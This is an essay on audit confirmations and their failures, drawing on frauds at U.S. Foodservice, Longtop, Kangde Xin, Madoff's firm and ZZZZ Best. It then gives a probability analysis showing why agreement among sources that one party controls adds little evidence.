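Deloitte used confirmations to test between 65% and 73% of the rebate receivables in its audits for 2000 and 2001. Writing to more suppliers would have added little assurance, because the same few executives could have called those suppliers too.

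Deloitte also checked whether suppliers were paying, but the company had several ways to mislead it. Suppliers often paid part of a rebate years in advance, on condition that U.S. Foodservice later bought enough to earn it. Lee testified about a ten-year agreement with Puritan Chemical under which U.S. Foodservice received $18 million at the start. An auditor who traced such a payment would find that the supplier had made it, but the company might have to give the money back. At year-end, the company also deducted invented rebates from its suppliers' bills, which made it look as though suppliers were paying off the receivable. It reversed many of these deductions early in the next year.

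The confirmation requests asked about terms, but several contained a printed statement that U.S. Foodservice had fully earned the money and had no further obligations, which the suppliers' representatives also signed. Asking about terms is less useful when the company being audited writes the answer and the supplier only has to sign it.

The contracts would have revealed the advance payments, but the executives told the auditors that most of the agreements were not in writing. Ahold had also hired a Deloitte team to do internal auditing at U.S. Foodservice. The team's manager asked for the suppliers' contracts, but management refused to produce a number of the documents she wanted. In February 2001 she described the refusals in a draft report, but a Deloitte partner told her to soften it. The final version stated only that Deloitte had been unable to get support for some items. The appeals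 court still found it more likely that U.S. Foodservice had deceived Deloitte than that Deloitte had knowingly or recklessly taken part in the fraud.

Some of the false letters contained oddly round figures. The SEC's complaints quote five letters for 2002, including one in which the seafood importer Rymer confirmed that it owed $19,314,630. In all five, the rebates earned during the year were exact multiples of $50,000, such as Rymer's $24,750,000. Rebates based on the pounds or cases a customer buys are rarely so round. The company could have said the figures were estimates, but the auditor could then have asked for the purchase volumes and rates behind them.

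Two of the five letters covered the same rebates. Both went to one salesman at C. F. Sauer, a condiment maker, one addressed to "CF Sauer Foods" and the other to "CF Sauer Condiments". According to the SEC, he signed both, confirming nearly $34 million in all, though his employer had not authorised him to sign confirmations.

### The supplier who wrote back

The fraud failed when a confirmation request reached someone who handled his company's accounts rather than its sales. *USA v. Kaiser* (Pooler, 2010), the ruling that overturned Kaiser's first conviction, describes a request to Heritage Bags that put its debt at more than $12 million. Heritage's finance chief, a former Deloitte auditor, wrote separately to Deloitte that the correct figure was $2.5 million, and mentioned a prepayment and a written agreement. Deloitte suspended the audit on February 11, 2003, after receiving this letter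 and other evidence of agreements with suppliers. Ahold announced the overstatement on February 24.

The manufacturer ConAgra gave a similar account to Restaurant Business. Five inaccurate requests had gone to its salespeople, but its spokesman said they should have gone to finance or accounting. One overstated a rebate by $6 million. Two sales representatives signed by mistake but also told the accounting department, which notified U.S. Foodservice and rejected the claims.

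A supplier's accountants have more reason than its salespeople to answer carefully. A salesperson may earn more by keeping the customer happy, and loses nothing personally by confirming an invented debt. An accountant who confirms a $36 million debt should have recorded it, and would have to explain to the supplier's own auditor why it isn't in the books.

### Longtop: what Deloitte wrote

Longtop Financial Technologies sold software to financial companies in China and was listed in New York. Deloitte's Chinese firm approved its accounts for six years, then resigned in May 2011 during the seventh audit. The firm explained why in a letter to the board's audit committee, which Going Concern's *Based on This Letter, You May Get the Impression That Deloitte Staff* reprints in full.

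Deloitte already had replies to its bank confirmations for Longtop when it made follow-up visits to certain banks. Bank staff told the auditors that they had no record of some transactions and that earlier confirmation replies were false. The deposit balances they gave differed significantly from those in the replies and in Longtop's books. They also reported large loans to Longtop that were missing from both the replies and the books.

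On May 17 Deloitte began a formal second round of confirmations. Longtop's officials, including its chief operating officer, stopped it within hours. The company phoned banks and told them that Deloitte was not its auditor. Its staff seized the second-round documents on bank premises. They also threatened to keep the auditors from leaving Longtop's offices unless the auditors left their files behind, and took some of the auditors' working papers.

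Three days later the chairman, Jia Xiao Gong, telephoned a Deloitte partner and admitted that Longtop had invented revenue in earlier periods and entered "fake cash" in its accounts as a result. He said "senior management" was involved. Wirecard's invented sales had also led to false cash balances. Paul Gillis, an accounting professor in Beijing, said in Reuters' *Auditors hit by cash fraud in China* (2011) that most frauds eventually show up in false cash balances.

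### Were the bankers corrupt?

Press accounts of Longtop focused on corrupt local bankers. A column excerpted in RealClearMarkets' *Chinese Frauds Fooled Even Big Investors* said it "appears" that Deloitte had sent the second round to bank headquarters, after local branches had verified the cash in earlier rounds. In the same column, John Hempton, a hedge fund manager, said that the Chinese banks "were in on the fraud, at least at branch level". Hempton had questioned Longtop's accounts before the collapse and stood to profit from the fall in its shares.

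Deloitte wrote none of this in its letter. It did not name the banks or mention headquarters or branches. It reported that the earlier replies were false, but did not say who had written them or how they had reached the auditors. According to the column, Deloitte, unlike Satyam's auditors, had obtained the replies directly from the banks. If so, someone inside the banks probably helped, but a company can also forge a reply after intercepting the auditors' request or giving them a false address.

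The bank staff Deloitte visited told the truth, so they probably did not send the false replies, unless they had changed their minds. Longtop also told the banks that Deloitte was not its auditor, a lie it would not have needed to tell accomplices. This evidence is equally consistent with one corrupt employee in an otherwise honest branch and with no corrupt employee.

The audit files might have settled the question. The SEC (2011) subpoenaed them in May, and in September it asked a court to enforce the subpoena because Deloitte had produced nothing. Deloitte argued that Chinese law prohibited it from handing them over. The two sides later asked the court to dismiss the enforcement case. In 2013 a judge dismissed a shareholder suit against Deloitte because the shareholders had not adequately alleged that the firm made a false statement or intended to deceive, according to Orrick's *In the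 SDNY, Hindsight Is No Substitute for Red Flags*.

Whoever wrote the false replies, Deloitte learned the truth by asking the banks again. Longtop stopped the formal second round of confirmations but not the auditors' visits to the banks, perhaps because it didn't know about the visits in time. By May 17 the auditors had heard enough to distrust the accounts, and Longtop's reaction strengthened the evidence.

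### Kangde Xin and the pooled account

At Kangde Xin, a Shenzhen-listed maker of laminating film, the problem was how to interpret a bank balance. The company reported about 12.2 billion yuan in a Bank of Beijing account that was part of a cash-pooling arrangement with its parent, Kangde Group, yet it had begun defaulting on its debts around the end of 2018.

In a cash pool, a bank moves money from the accounts of a group's companies into one main account, usually the parent's. The group can then use one subsidiary's spare cash to fund another instead of borrowing.

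Suppose a subsidiary receives 100 million yuan from customers and the bank moves it to the parent the same day, leaving the subsidiary's own account empty. The bank still tracks how much each company has put into the pool, so its screen may show 100 million beside the subsidiary's name. If the parent then spends 70 million, the screen may still show 100 million, even though only 30 million is left in the pool.

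A bank employee could correctly copy the figure of 100 million yuan from the bank's system for an auditor, even though the subsidiary no longer has that money in the bank. The subsidiary instead has a claim on its parent, which is worth 100 million only if the parent can repay it. Logging in to the bank's website would expose a forged letter, but here it would show the auditor the same number.

The authorities concluded that the company's accounts were false in any case. It had overstated its profits by 11.9 billion yuan over the four years to 2018, according to Caixin's *Serial Defaulter Kangde Xin Barred From Debt Financing* (2019), which is close to the disputed balance. A pooled account would be a convenient place to record invented profits, but the match may be partly chance, since a company's cash also depends on its borrowing and investment.

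Bank of Beijing had also helped Kangde Xin sell short-term notes to investors, which gave it a reason to avoid awkward questions about the company's cash. Caixin's *Bank of Beijing Banned From Bond Underwriting for Kangde Xin Link* (2020) reports that a self-regulatory body for the bond market suspended the bank from underwriting bonds for six months that year. The body accused the bank of failing to investigate the company properly before the sales and to monitor it afterwards. Those accusations concern the notes and do not establish that the bank misled an auditor about the account.

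For a pooled account, the auditor should ask the bank how much the company could withdraw that day without anyone else's consent, who else can draw on the money, and how much is in the main account. The auditor should also get a copy of the pooling agreement from the bank. A bank employee can answer these questions honestly and quickly, and the answers would show whether the balance is a deposit or a claim on the parent company.

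### Whom to ask, and what to ask them

Another department of the same organization is often the easiest second source. For a supplier or customer, the auditor should write to the finance department and ask it to confirm that the debt appears in its own books. For a bank, the auditor can ask head office to check a branch's reply. In the Wirecard case, the two Philippine banks disowned documents and suspected that junior employees had been involved. This only helps if head office checks the bank's central records, so the auditor should make sure it doesn't just forward the question to the branch.

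This doesn't work at a small supplier where the owner signs. Koch's owner and Rymer's president were the most senior people available. In such cases the auditor needs figures that can be checked against other records, such as the 45 million pounds of chicken in Koch's letter. U.S. Foodservice could raise the rebate by exaggerating how much it had bought, but recording an extra 34 million pounds of chicken in its books would also have raised its costs. Comparing the letter with the purchase invoices could have exposed the difference.

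Auditors should also ask open questions about terms. They can ask a supplier for the contract and any other letter about the balance, rather than asking it to agree that no conditions apply. A supplier with a side letter must then reveal it or tell a second, more explicit lie. Some of the people who signed false confirmations for U.S. Foodservice were uneasy enough to demand written protection, and a direct question might have persuaded a few of them to stop.

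Auditors can rarely achieve complete surprise, since banks and customers usually want the company's permission before they answer. But the auditor can get permission early to contact every bank and major supplier, and choose later which ones to call. U.S. Foodservice had time to coach its suppliers because Kaiser signed the requests and knew who would receive them. If the auditor calls a supplier's finance department unannounced on the day the letter goes out, the company has much less time to coach the supplier.

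The auditor should also estimate what the person answering stands to lose by telling the truth. The client's purchase records show how much it buys from each supplier, and a large supplier may publish its total sales. If the client provides half of a supplier's revenue, or most of a salesperson's commission, a signature from that supplier is weak evidence on its own. So is one from a bank that hopes to be repaid from the client's next bond issue.

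## Checks that a forged document cannot satisfy

A few famous frauds are a poor sample for judging confirmations, because people rarely write about the years when a bank correctly confirmed an honest balance. The wider evidence is thin, but it helps show where confirmations work and where auditors need another kind of check.

### The record of confirmations

Caster, Elder and Janvrin reviewed the academic research and the SEC's published enforcement cases in *A Summary of Research and Enforcement Release Evidence on Confirmation Use* (2008). They concluded that letters to customers can be good evidence that receivables exist, but are of limited use for checking many other claims managers make about their accounts. Many customers don't reply, some reply wrongly, and customers are better at noticing errors in one direction than the other. In the enforcement cases, auditors had failed to check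 who sent a reply, customers had colluded with managers, and companies had hidden side agreements.

In a follow-up, *Enforcement Release Evidence on the Audit Confirmation Process*, Janvrin, Caster and Elder (2010) found cases where auditors might have detected the fraud if they had confirmed more items, such as large cash balances, securities or the terms of major deals. In some cases, managers had asked the auditors not to confirm particular accounts.

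These studies can't show how often confirmations fail. The SEC brings cases over audits that went wrong, so its cases are unlikely to include frauds that a confirmation stopped early or that a manager never tried because the auditor would write to the bank. When the PCAOB adopted its new standard in 2023, it still lacked the data to quantify the benefits or costs, and it expected both to be "relatively modest".

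### Should confirmation be compulsory?

The PCAOB argued that evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than the company's own records, and that auditors were not getting enough of it. Its inspectors had found audits at large and small firms in which the company's staff sent or received the confirmations, or in which nobody verified where an electronic reply came from.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had opposed compulsory confirmation of receivables when the PCAOB first raised the subject. GAO (2009) complained that the board offered no evidence for keeping the rule, despite having 70 years of American audits to study. It feared that auditors would spend too much time on letters where the risk was low, and too little thinking about risk where a customer might be colluding with the company. Business had also changed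 since 1939, and many companies now pay outside contractors to handle their bills and answer confirmation requests, so the person replying may have no relationship with the company being audited.

The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the auditors of American public companies, made similar objections to the PCAOB's December 2022 proposal. It warned of a "checklist" mentality, using the example of a utility with many small household accounts, most of which customers pay promptly. An auditor who writes to those customers will get few answers and then have to check later payments anyway. The group also worried that the PCAOB was encouraging the public to expect confirmations to uncover most frauds, when they are much less effective against collusion. The group had an interest in the outcome because its members would have to do the extra work, but the false letters that suppliers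 signed for U.S. Foodservice support its point about collusion.

The PCAOB's proposal gave auditors no alternative to confirming cash. After receiving comments on the proposal, the PCAOB let auditors read the bank's records instead. It kept the general duty for both cash and receivables, but only where the account is significant.

Mandatory confirmation is easier to justify for cash than for receivables. A company usually has far fewer bank accounts than customers, and a bank knows exactly what it owes. The critics wanted auditors to decide based on their assessment of risk, but a company that forges bank statements makes its cash look like the safest item in the accounts. A related PCAOB standard used to give the existence of cash as an example of a claim that might carry little risk, so that the auditor might not need to test it directly, but the board deleted the word "cash" from that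 passage as part of its 2023 changes.

For receivables, GAO's objection is harder to answer. A rule can make an auditor write to customers, but it can't make the customers independent.

### Asking for a payment

An auditor can test whether a cash balance exists by asking the company to transfer some of it. The auditor picks the account and the amount, and the company must send the money that day to an account at a bank the auditor can check directly. A forged statement cannot satisfy this test because the money has to arrive at the other bank. EY reportedly tried this at Wirecard in 2020, and the transfer never arrived.

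The test costs little when the money is in an ordinary current account. It costs more if the company has to break a fixed deposit and lose interest, or move money across a border and pay tax. A genuine trustee may also need other people's consent before releasing anything.

A company can pass a payment test by borrowing money or reusing its own. Suppose it claims to have $1 billion, split equally among five accounts, but really has $200 million. If the auditor tests one account each week, the company can send the same $200 million five times. To prevent this, the auditor should require payments from all five accounts on the same day, check that each payment came from the account in question, and look for new loans around that date.

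Bernard Madoff, a New York broker who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, passed tests like this for decades. He told clients he was investing their money but used new deposits to pay anyone who wanted to withdraw. In 1992 the SEC acted against some of the people who collected money for him, for selling unregistered investments. According to the SEC's later complaint against two of his programmers, Madoff returned more than $300 million to the investors, and many of them promptly gave it back to him.

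The SEC had suspected a Ponzi scheme, but the repayment seems to have ended that suspicion. The agency's inspector general told the Senate that the staff seemed not to have considered that Madoff might have taken the money from other clients (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). The repayment showed only that he could repay one group of investors. His scheme did not collapse until December 2008, after clients had asked for about $7 billion at nearly the same time.

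Auditors can check receivables without the company doing anything special, because real customers pay their bills. GAO gives later payment as an example of reliable evidence that could make a confirmation letter unnecessary. But the auditor has to see the payment and the payer's name in the bank's own records. Satyam's auditors looked for customer payments in forged bank statements. At U.S. Foodservice, some of the real payments were advances that the company might have to return.

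### Asking a central record-keeper: the Madoff case

Madoff told clients that he bought shares in large American companies and used options to limit losses. According to the SEC's complaint, he and his staff instead chose past prices that would have produced a profit. A computer then divided the imaginary trades among thousands of accounts and printed the confirmations.

Someone checking these trades could use the records of the Depository Trust Company (DTC) instead of relying on Madoff's paperwork. DTC is the central securities depository in the United States, and it records which member firm holds which shares. When one broker buys shares from another, DTC moves them from the seller's account to the buyer's. Because DTC also determines who owes cash and shares when a trade settles, nearly every firm compares its own records with DTC's daily. Madoff's firm had a DTC account for a separate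 trading business that was at least partly genuine. But he could not add shares to that account by inventing a purchase, because no other broker would have delivered them.

After the collapse, consultants working for the inspector general compared Madoff's confirmations with DTC's records, which examiners could have done years earlier. *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (SEC Office of Inspector General, 2009) gives the results for 14 large companies' shares on January 26, 2005. Madoff's confirmations to a single client, the fund Fairfield Sentry, added up to 35,682,300 shares. DTC's records showed 90,200 for his whole firm, and most of those probably belonged to the genuine business.

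The consultants also checked trading volume. Statements for two funds run by another client, Kingate, showed trades of 1,643,600 Oracle shares on March 14, 2005. Madoff's firm had reported to Nasdaq only about 136,850 shares for all its Oracle trading that day.

The SEC came close to making this check several times:

- In 1992 its examiners wanted DTC's records, but got them from Madoff instead of from DTC.
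- In December 2003 examiners drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator, NASD, for trading data. They never sent it, and said that reviewing the data would have taken too long.
- In May 2005 a second team asked Barclays, which Madoff had said cleared his trades in London, about his activity. Barclays replied that he had recently opened an account but there had been no recent transactions in it. It also mentioned a relationship with its British affiliate, which the team never contacted.
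- In a later investigation, enforcement staff asked NASD whether Madoff held any options on a certain date. He did not, and they took it no further.

In 2006 Madoff gave the SEC his DTC account number and expected to be caught within days. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general's office, according to the ABA Journal's *Madoff Thought Jig Was Up in 2006, But SEC Didn't Check Trades*. Nobody checked the account, and the fraud lasted two more years.

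SEC inspector general Kotz found that the agency never verified Madoff's trading with an independent third party in sixteen years of complaints. The staff often caught Madoff in contradictions, but then asked him to explain them. One senior examiner said that somebody running a Ponzi scheme is "not going to hesitate to lie or create records", according to Kotz's summary, quoted in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*.

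The abandoned examinations also did harm. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured some of them. They could not have known that the SEC had not checked whether the trades took place.

An auditor can easily check with a central record-keeper if it has the right to ask. The SEC had that right, but Madoff's clients and their auditors had no right to see the trades that his firm reported to Nasdaq or settled through the clearing house. A client could only ask Madoff to prove where its shares were.

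One client's accounting firm did so, and Madoff's staff showed forged DTC reports to the firm, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Charges Two Former Computer Programmers for Bernard L. Madoff* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2009). The programmers, Jerome O'Hara and George Perez, wrote software that produced these reports, along with false order times and random transaction details to make the trades look real. A jury convicted both men in 2014. The forged reports worked because the accountants received them through Madoff. Similarly, the bank letter for Bonlat that reached Grant Thornton had not come from Bank of America.

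A fraudster can also claim that the assets are held somewhere the record-keeper doesn't cover. Madoff told examiners that he traded in Europe before the American markets opened. On some days, Fairfield's papers showed its whole portfolio in US Treasury bills. A broker can keep these at American or foreign depositories, so no single institution could have given the total. Madoff's programmers also changed the names of account holders in the records, to help explain why the SEC wouldn't find the clients' shares at the Depository Trust Company (DTC).

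The consultants pointed out that few people traded American shares in Europe at those hours, so Madoff could hardly have bought and sold several hundred thousand shares of one company there each morning. An examiner who accepted Madoff's claim that he traded in Europe should at least have asked European regulators for the records.

### Inspecting the asset

Auditors can inspect physical assets such as warehouses and building sites, unlike bank balances. Inspection takes time and travel, and sometimes a specialist who knows what the asset should look like. It has a good reputation because buildings are hard to forge, but a company may still be able to deceive the auditor by presenting a borrowed building as its own.

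ZZZZ Best was a Californian carpet-cleaning company that Barry Minkow started as a teenager. By 1986 it reported that most of its revenue came from restoring buildings after fires and floods, under contracts with insurers. The restoration work was almost entirely fictitious. When the company's auditor, Ernst & Whinney, insisted on seeing a large job in Sacramento, Minkow's associates posed as prospective tenants to get into a suitable building for a weekend. They put up ZZZZ Best signs and showed the audit partner around.

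The partner saw real construction work in a real building, but neither had anything to do with ZZZZ Best. A call to the owner could have revealed this, but the company had allowed the visit only on condition of confidentiality, and the auditors had agreed in writing not to contact the owner, the contractors or the insurers. When they later asked to see a finished job, the company leased an incomplete building in San Diego and paid to have it fitted out. ZZZZ Best collapsed in July 1987, after its market value had passed $200 million, and Minkow went to prison.

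In the salad oil fraud of 1963, inspectors looked at the right asset but measured it badly. Anthony "Tino" De Angelis ran Allied Crude Vegetable Oil, which stored soybean oil in large tanks in Bayonne, New Jersey. A subsidiary of American Express inspected the tanks and issued receipts for the oil, which De Angelis used as security for loans. But most of the tanks contained mainly water. Because oil floats, inspectors saw oil when they opened the hatch and got oil when they sampled from the top. De Angelis's workers also pumped the same oil through pipes from tank to tank ahead of the inspectors.

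When Allied went bankrupt that November, lenders and traders lost more than $150 million. American Express was reputable and apparently didn't intend to deceive anyone, so if a lender had asked it to confirm the receipts, it would probably have confirmed them in good faith and been wrong. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor ordinarily gets written confirmation of goods in an outside warehouse, and considers further tests if the goods make up a large share of the company's assets.

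De Angelis's two tricks need different remedies. To find the water, inspectors have to sample each tank at several depths, including the bottom. To stop workers from moving the oil, inspectors have to measure all the tanks at once or seal each one after measuring it. At ZZZZ Best, the auditors needed to choose the site themselves, arrive on an ordinary working day, and find out from the owner who had hired the builders.

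### Looking for the consequences of real money

A real asset has effects that an auditor can look for without asking anyone to confirm the asset. A deposit earns interest, a large trade needs a counterparty, and a company with plenty of cash has less reason to borrow.

Interest gives an estimate of the average balance over a year:

average balance = interest received ÷ interest rate.

A company that reports $500 million in the bank at 3% should receive about $15 million a year in interest. If it received $2 million, the average balance was closer to $67 million, unless much of the money was in accounts that pay less. This calculation can also expose a company that borrows $400 million for the last day of the year. The bank will truthfully confirm a high balance, but one day's interest will hardly change the annual total.

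A company that invents a bank balance may also invent the interest on it, as Satyam did. The auditor therefore needs to see the interest arrive in an account whose records come directly from the bank. In countries where banks deduct tax on interest, the auditor can also check the interest against the tax authority's records, because the bank reports the deduction.

Borrowing is a looser test of whether reported cash exists. A company that earns 3% on $1 billion in cash while paying 7% on $1 billion of debt loses $40 million a year by not repaying the debt with the cash. Parmalat kept borrowing while reporting billions in cash and securities. There can be honest reasons to do this, such as cash in a foreign subsidiary that the parent can't withdraw without paying heavy tax, but an auditor can ask which subsidiary has the money and what the tax would be.

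In the salad oil case, De Angelis's receipts eventually represented more oil than public official statistics showed in the entire country. A lender who compared the two would have known something was wrong without inspecting the tanks.

Several private firms used the same reasoning on Madoff without the SEC's powers. In internal emails that the SEC found in 2004, employees of one firm tried to work out how he could be trading the options he claimed to trade. They reasoned that the exchanges did not have enough volume for him to be trading there, and they found it inconceivable that he had enough trading partners for private deals. Other firms noticed that nobody seemed to have taken the other side of his trades. The SEC saw the same warning signs and dismissed them, but numerous firms concluded, according to Kotz, that investing with Madoff was unwise.

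Madoff's genuine trading business had at least ten full-time programmers working on the software that received, executed and reported orders. The computer for his much larger advisory business had no working programs for executing trades or communicating with a clearing house. An examiner who asked to watch an order go through at Madoff's office would have learned more than from reading more statements.

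Looking for consequences takes little effort, but it usually produces suspicion rather than proof. A clever fraudster will have an explanation, as Madoff did when he told the SEC that he had stopped using options. The auditor then has to test the explanation through a payment, an inspection or a question to the right record-keeper. The method still helps because the fraudster has to anticipate which consequence the auditor will look for, and each one he invents creates more records that have to match.

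### Who uncovers frauds

Auditors detect only a small share of the large frauds that become public. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined who first brought to light 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10% and the SEC for 7%.

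Money seems to be one reason employees report fraud. In health care, where a whistleblower can collect a share of what the government recovers, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. An employee who has seen false invoices being made doesn't need a confirmation to know about the fraud, but may lose a job by reporting it.

These shares probably understate how much auditors detect. If an auditor finds a false balance and makes the company correct it before publishing its accounts, the case does not enter the sample. The study also covers many kinds of alleged fraud, some of which a bank confirmation would not have revealed.

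The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, found a similar pattern more recently in the 1,921 cases it collected for its 2024 *Report to the Nations*. Tips uncovered 43% of the cases, and external audits uncovered 3%. More than half of the tips came from employees. However, most of these cases involve employees stealing from their employer, which external auditors are not mainly looking for.

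Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024) that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to hire new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny. The researchers compared how much fraud came out at those companies and at others.

Insiders are not a dependable safeguard either. According to prosecutors, O'Hara and Perez told Madoff in 2006 that they would no longer lie for him. A handwritten note in O'Hara's desk read, "Next time, I say 'ask Frank'", apparently meaning Frank DiPascali, who ran the fraud day to day. Madoff told DiPascali to pay them whatever they wanted. They each got a raise of about 25% and a bonus of about $60,000 after tax, and they did not go to the authorities.

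## How much agreement among sources is worth

Madoff's trade confirmations matched his depository reports because his staff had forged both. An auditor with matching documents often can't tell whether they came from several outsiders or one forger. Even so, basic probability limits how much the match should reassure the auditor.

### The limit on agreement

Suppose an auditor asks n sources whether a company has the cash it reports, and all n say yes. To judge whether the cash is there, the auditor compares how likely those answers would be if it were there with how likely they would be if it were missing.

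If the money is there, assume for now that every source confirms it, so the probability of full agreement is 1.

If the money is missing, full agreement can come about in two ways. With probability c, one party controls all n sources, and they all falsely confirm the balance. Otherwise nobody controls them, and each can only be wrong by its own mistake, for instance because a clerk signs without looking. Let e be the probability that one such source falsely confirms the balance. If the mistakes are independent, all n sources make them together with probability e multiplied by itself n times, or eⁿ. Putting the two cases together:

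probability of full agreement if the money is missing = c + (1 − c)eⁿ

Dividing 1 by this probability gives the factor by which agreement favours the honest explanation:

factor = 1 ÷ (c + (1 − c)eⁿ)

Adding more sources reduces eⁿ but doesn't change c, so the factor can approach 1/c but never exceed it.

The table shows the factor when e is 5%. All inputs in this section are illustrative because nobody has measured them for real audits.

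| Sources that agree | Independent (c = 0) | c = 1% | c = 10% | c = 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 17 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 400 | 80 | 9.8 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 99 | 10.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 3,200,000 | 100 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

Agreement among five independent sources raises the odds that the company is honest by a factor of about 3.2 million. If a company with missing money has an even chance of controlling all five, the factor is 2, and the first source accounts for nearly all of that increase.

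Suppose an auditor checks five sources at each of 10,000 companies, and the cash is missing at 100 of them, or 1%. At the other 9,900, all five sources truthfully agree that the cash is there. At 50 of the 100, one party controls the sources, and they falsely agree. At the remaining 50, the sources are independent and almost never all make the same mistake. The auditor therefore sees full agreement at 9,950 companies, and the cash is missing at 50 of them, so five matching answers have only halved the risk, from 1% to about 0.5%. An auditor who assumed the sources were always independent would put the risk at about one in 317 million.

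### One source outside the company's control

Suppose the auditor adds a sixth source that the company can't influence, such as a bank contacted through the regulator's list. If this source falsely confirms a missing balance 2% of the time, only one of the 50 frauds that passed the first five checks also passes this one. The money is then missing at one of 9,901 companies, or 0.01%, and the factor has risen from 2 to 100.

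The outside source alone would have given a factor of 50, so the other five together only doubled it. At Wirecard, the letters from Citadelle and Al Alam about a single balance were like two of those five, because both firms were apparently under common control.

The auditor may also be wrong about the sixth source. If there is a 10% chance that whoever controls the first five also controls the sixth, the factor falls from 100 to about 17, and at a 50% chance it falls to about 4. Checking the bank's address and telephone number lowers this chance, so it is much more useful here than collecting a seventh letter.

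A company may also control only some of the sources. If it controls four out of five, agreement among all five is worth roughly as much as the fifth source alone, because only the fifth is free to contradict the company. An auditor should therefore ask which source the company would find hardest to influence.

Honest sources can also make the same mistakes without anyone controlling them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judge models shared so many mistakes that their votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones.

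### Why control is likely in an old fraud

The probability c applies only to companies whose money is missing, so it can be large even though most companies have never forged a confirmation. It is probably close to 1 for a fraud that has already gone undetected through several audits.

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 frauds in their first year, 100 (1%) involve a company that controls both of the sources its auditor uses. In the other 9,900, each source independently has a 5% chance of falsely confirming the balance. All 100 controlled frauds pass the audit, but only about 25 of the others do, because both sources have to be wrong. About 80% of the frauds that survive the first year therefore involve control of both sources. After a second audit of the same kind, the proportion is above 99.9%.

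The first clean audit favours the honest explanation by a factor of 80, but the second multiplies that by only 1.25. A tenth year of clean letters from the same trustee gives the auditor almost no new evidence. If there is a fraud, the people running it have probably learned to pass the usual checks, though this doesn't make an old company more likely to be a fraud than a new one. Wasendorf passed the paper confirmations at Peregrine for years and gave up when NFA changed the method.

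A predictable list of checks raises c for a related reason. Suppose an auditor could use any of 20 checks, and a company has enough money and accomplices to corrupt five. If the auditor uses the same five every year, the company corrupts those. If the auditor picks five at random after the company has corrupted its five, the chance that all the auditor's checks are corrupt is one in 15,504.

That figure holds only if the company has to corrupt each check separately. If all 20 requests pass through the company's post room, one dishonest employee there can control them all, and selecting the requests at random gives no protection. The auditor therefore has to vary how the requests are sent as well as what they ask.

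### Why one contradiction can outweigh many agreements

Suppose the five sources confirm the balance, but the outside bank replies that it has no such account. Suppose also that the bank would give this answer 98% of the time if the money were missing and, because banks make mistakes, 1% of the time if the account were real. The denial then multiplies the odds of fraud by 98.

The five agreeing sources favour the honest explanation by a factor of only 2, so the evidence as a whole still favours missing money by a factor of 49. An auditor who initially saw a 1% chance that money was missing should now put it at about 33%, which is far from proof but ample reason for a telephone call.

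An auditor who believed that the five sources were independent would reach a very different conclusion. Their agreement would outweigh the bank's denial by 3.2 million to 98, leaving a risk of about one in three million. The auditor could then sensibly assume that the bank had made a mistake and accept the first innocent explanation. Satyam's auditors did roughly this with the banks' direct replies. Accepting an innocent explanation would have been reasonable if the letters that came through Satyam had been independent evidence.

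### Agreement that is too good to be true

So far the honest sources have always agreed, but real customers' records often differ from the company's for innocent reasons. Suppose each of 100 genuine customers agrees with the company's figure 95% of the time. All 100 will then agree only about 0.6% of the time. If the receivables are false and c is 50%, full agreement occurs half the time. Full agreement is therefore about 84 times as likely if the receivables are false as if they are genuine.

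Honest replies to a large set of confirmation requests usually include a few exceptions, so perfect agreement can be suspicious. This gives a reason for the warning in ISA 505 that an unusually high response rate can be a sign of fraud. Agreement is much less suspicious for a single bank balance, which an honest bank should almost always get right. A careful forger can also add a few harmless exceptions to a large set of replies, so a normal number of exceptions isn't reassuring by itself.

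Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the general effect in *Too good to be true*. In their police line-up example, they drew on earlier experiments to assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and that in those a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

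If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three witnesses who all identify the suspect raise the probability of guilt to about 94%. A fourth who agrees lowers it, and by the thirteenth it is about 52%, barely above where it started. It never reaches 95%, however many witnesses agree. Thirteen witnesses at a fair line-up would almost never all identify the suspect, even a guilty one, so if all thirteen do, the line-up was almost certainly biased. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

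These results assume that a biased line-up affects every witness. If the police ran a separate line-up for each witness, with different people in it, the bias would be less likely to recur. The equivalent for an auditor would be to send each confirmation request by a different route.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court. It tried most capital cases with 23 judges, and acquitted the defendant if all of them voted to convict. The Talmud explains the rule by the need to delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. In the model, the rule also reduces false convictions, because a unanimous vote is more likely to come from a biased trial than from a fair one. But the model treats the judges' votes as independent, even though judges who hear a case together talk to each other.

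Their third example has the same formula as this section. A common computer test for whether a large number is prime wrongly accepts a composite number (one that isn't prime) at most a quarter of the time. Programmers repeat it, and after 64 runs the chance of error should be at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But a fault in the computer's memory could change the program so that it accepts everything. If p is the probability of such a fault, the chance of accepting a composite number after k tests is

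p + (1 − p)(1/4)ᵏ

Here p corresponds to c, and 1/4 to e. For a program that stays in memory for a month, the paper puts p at about 2.6 in 10 trillion, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. Running the test a thousand more times would not reduce p, but using memory that detects and corrects its own errors would.

### What philosophers say about agreeing witnesses

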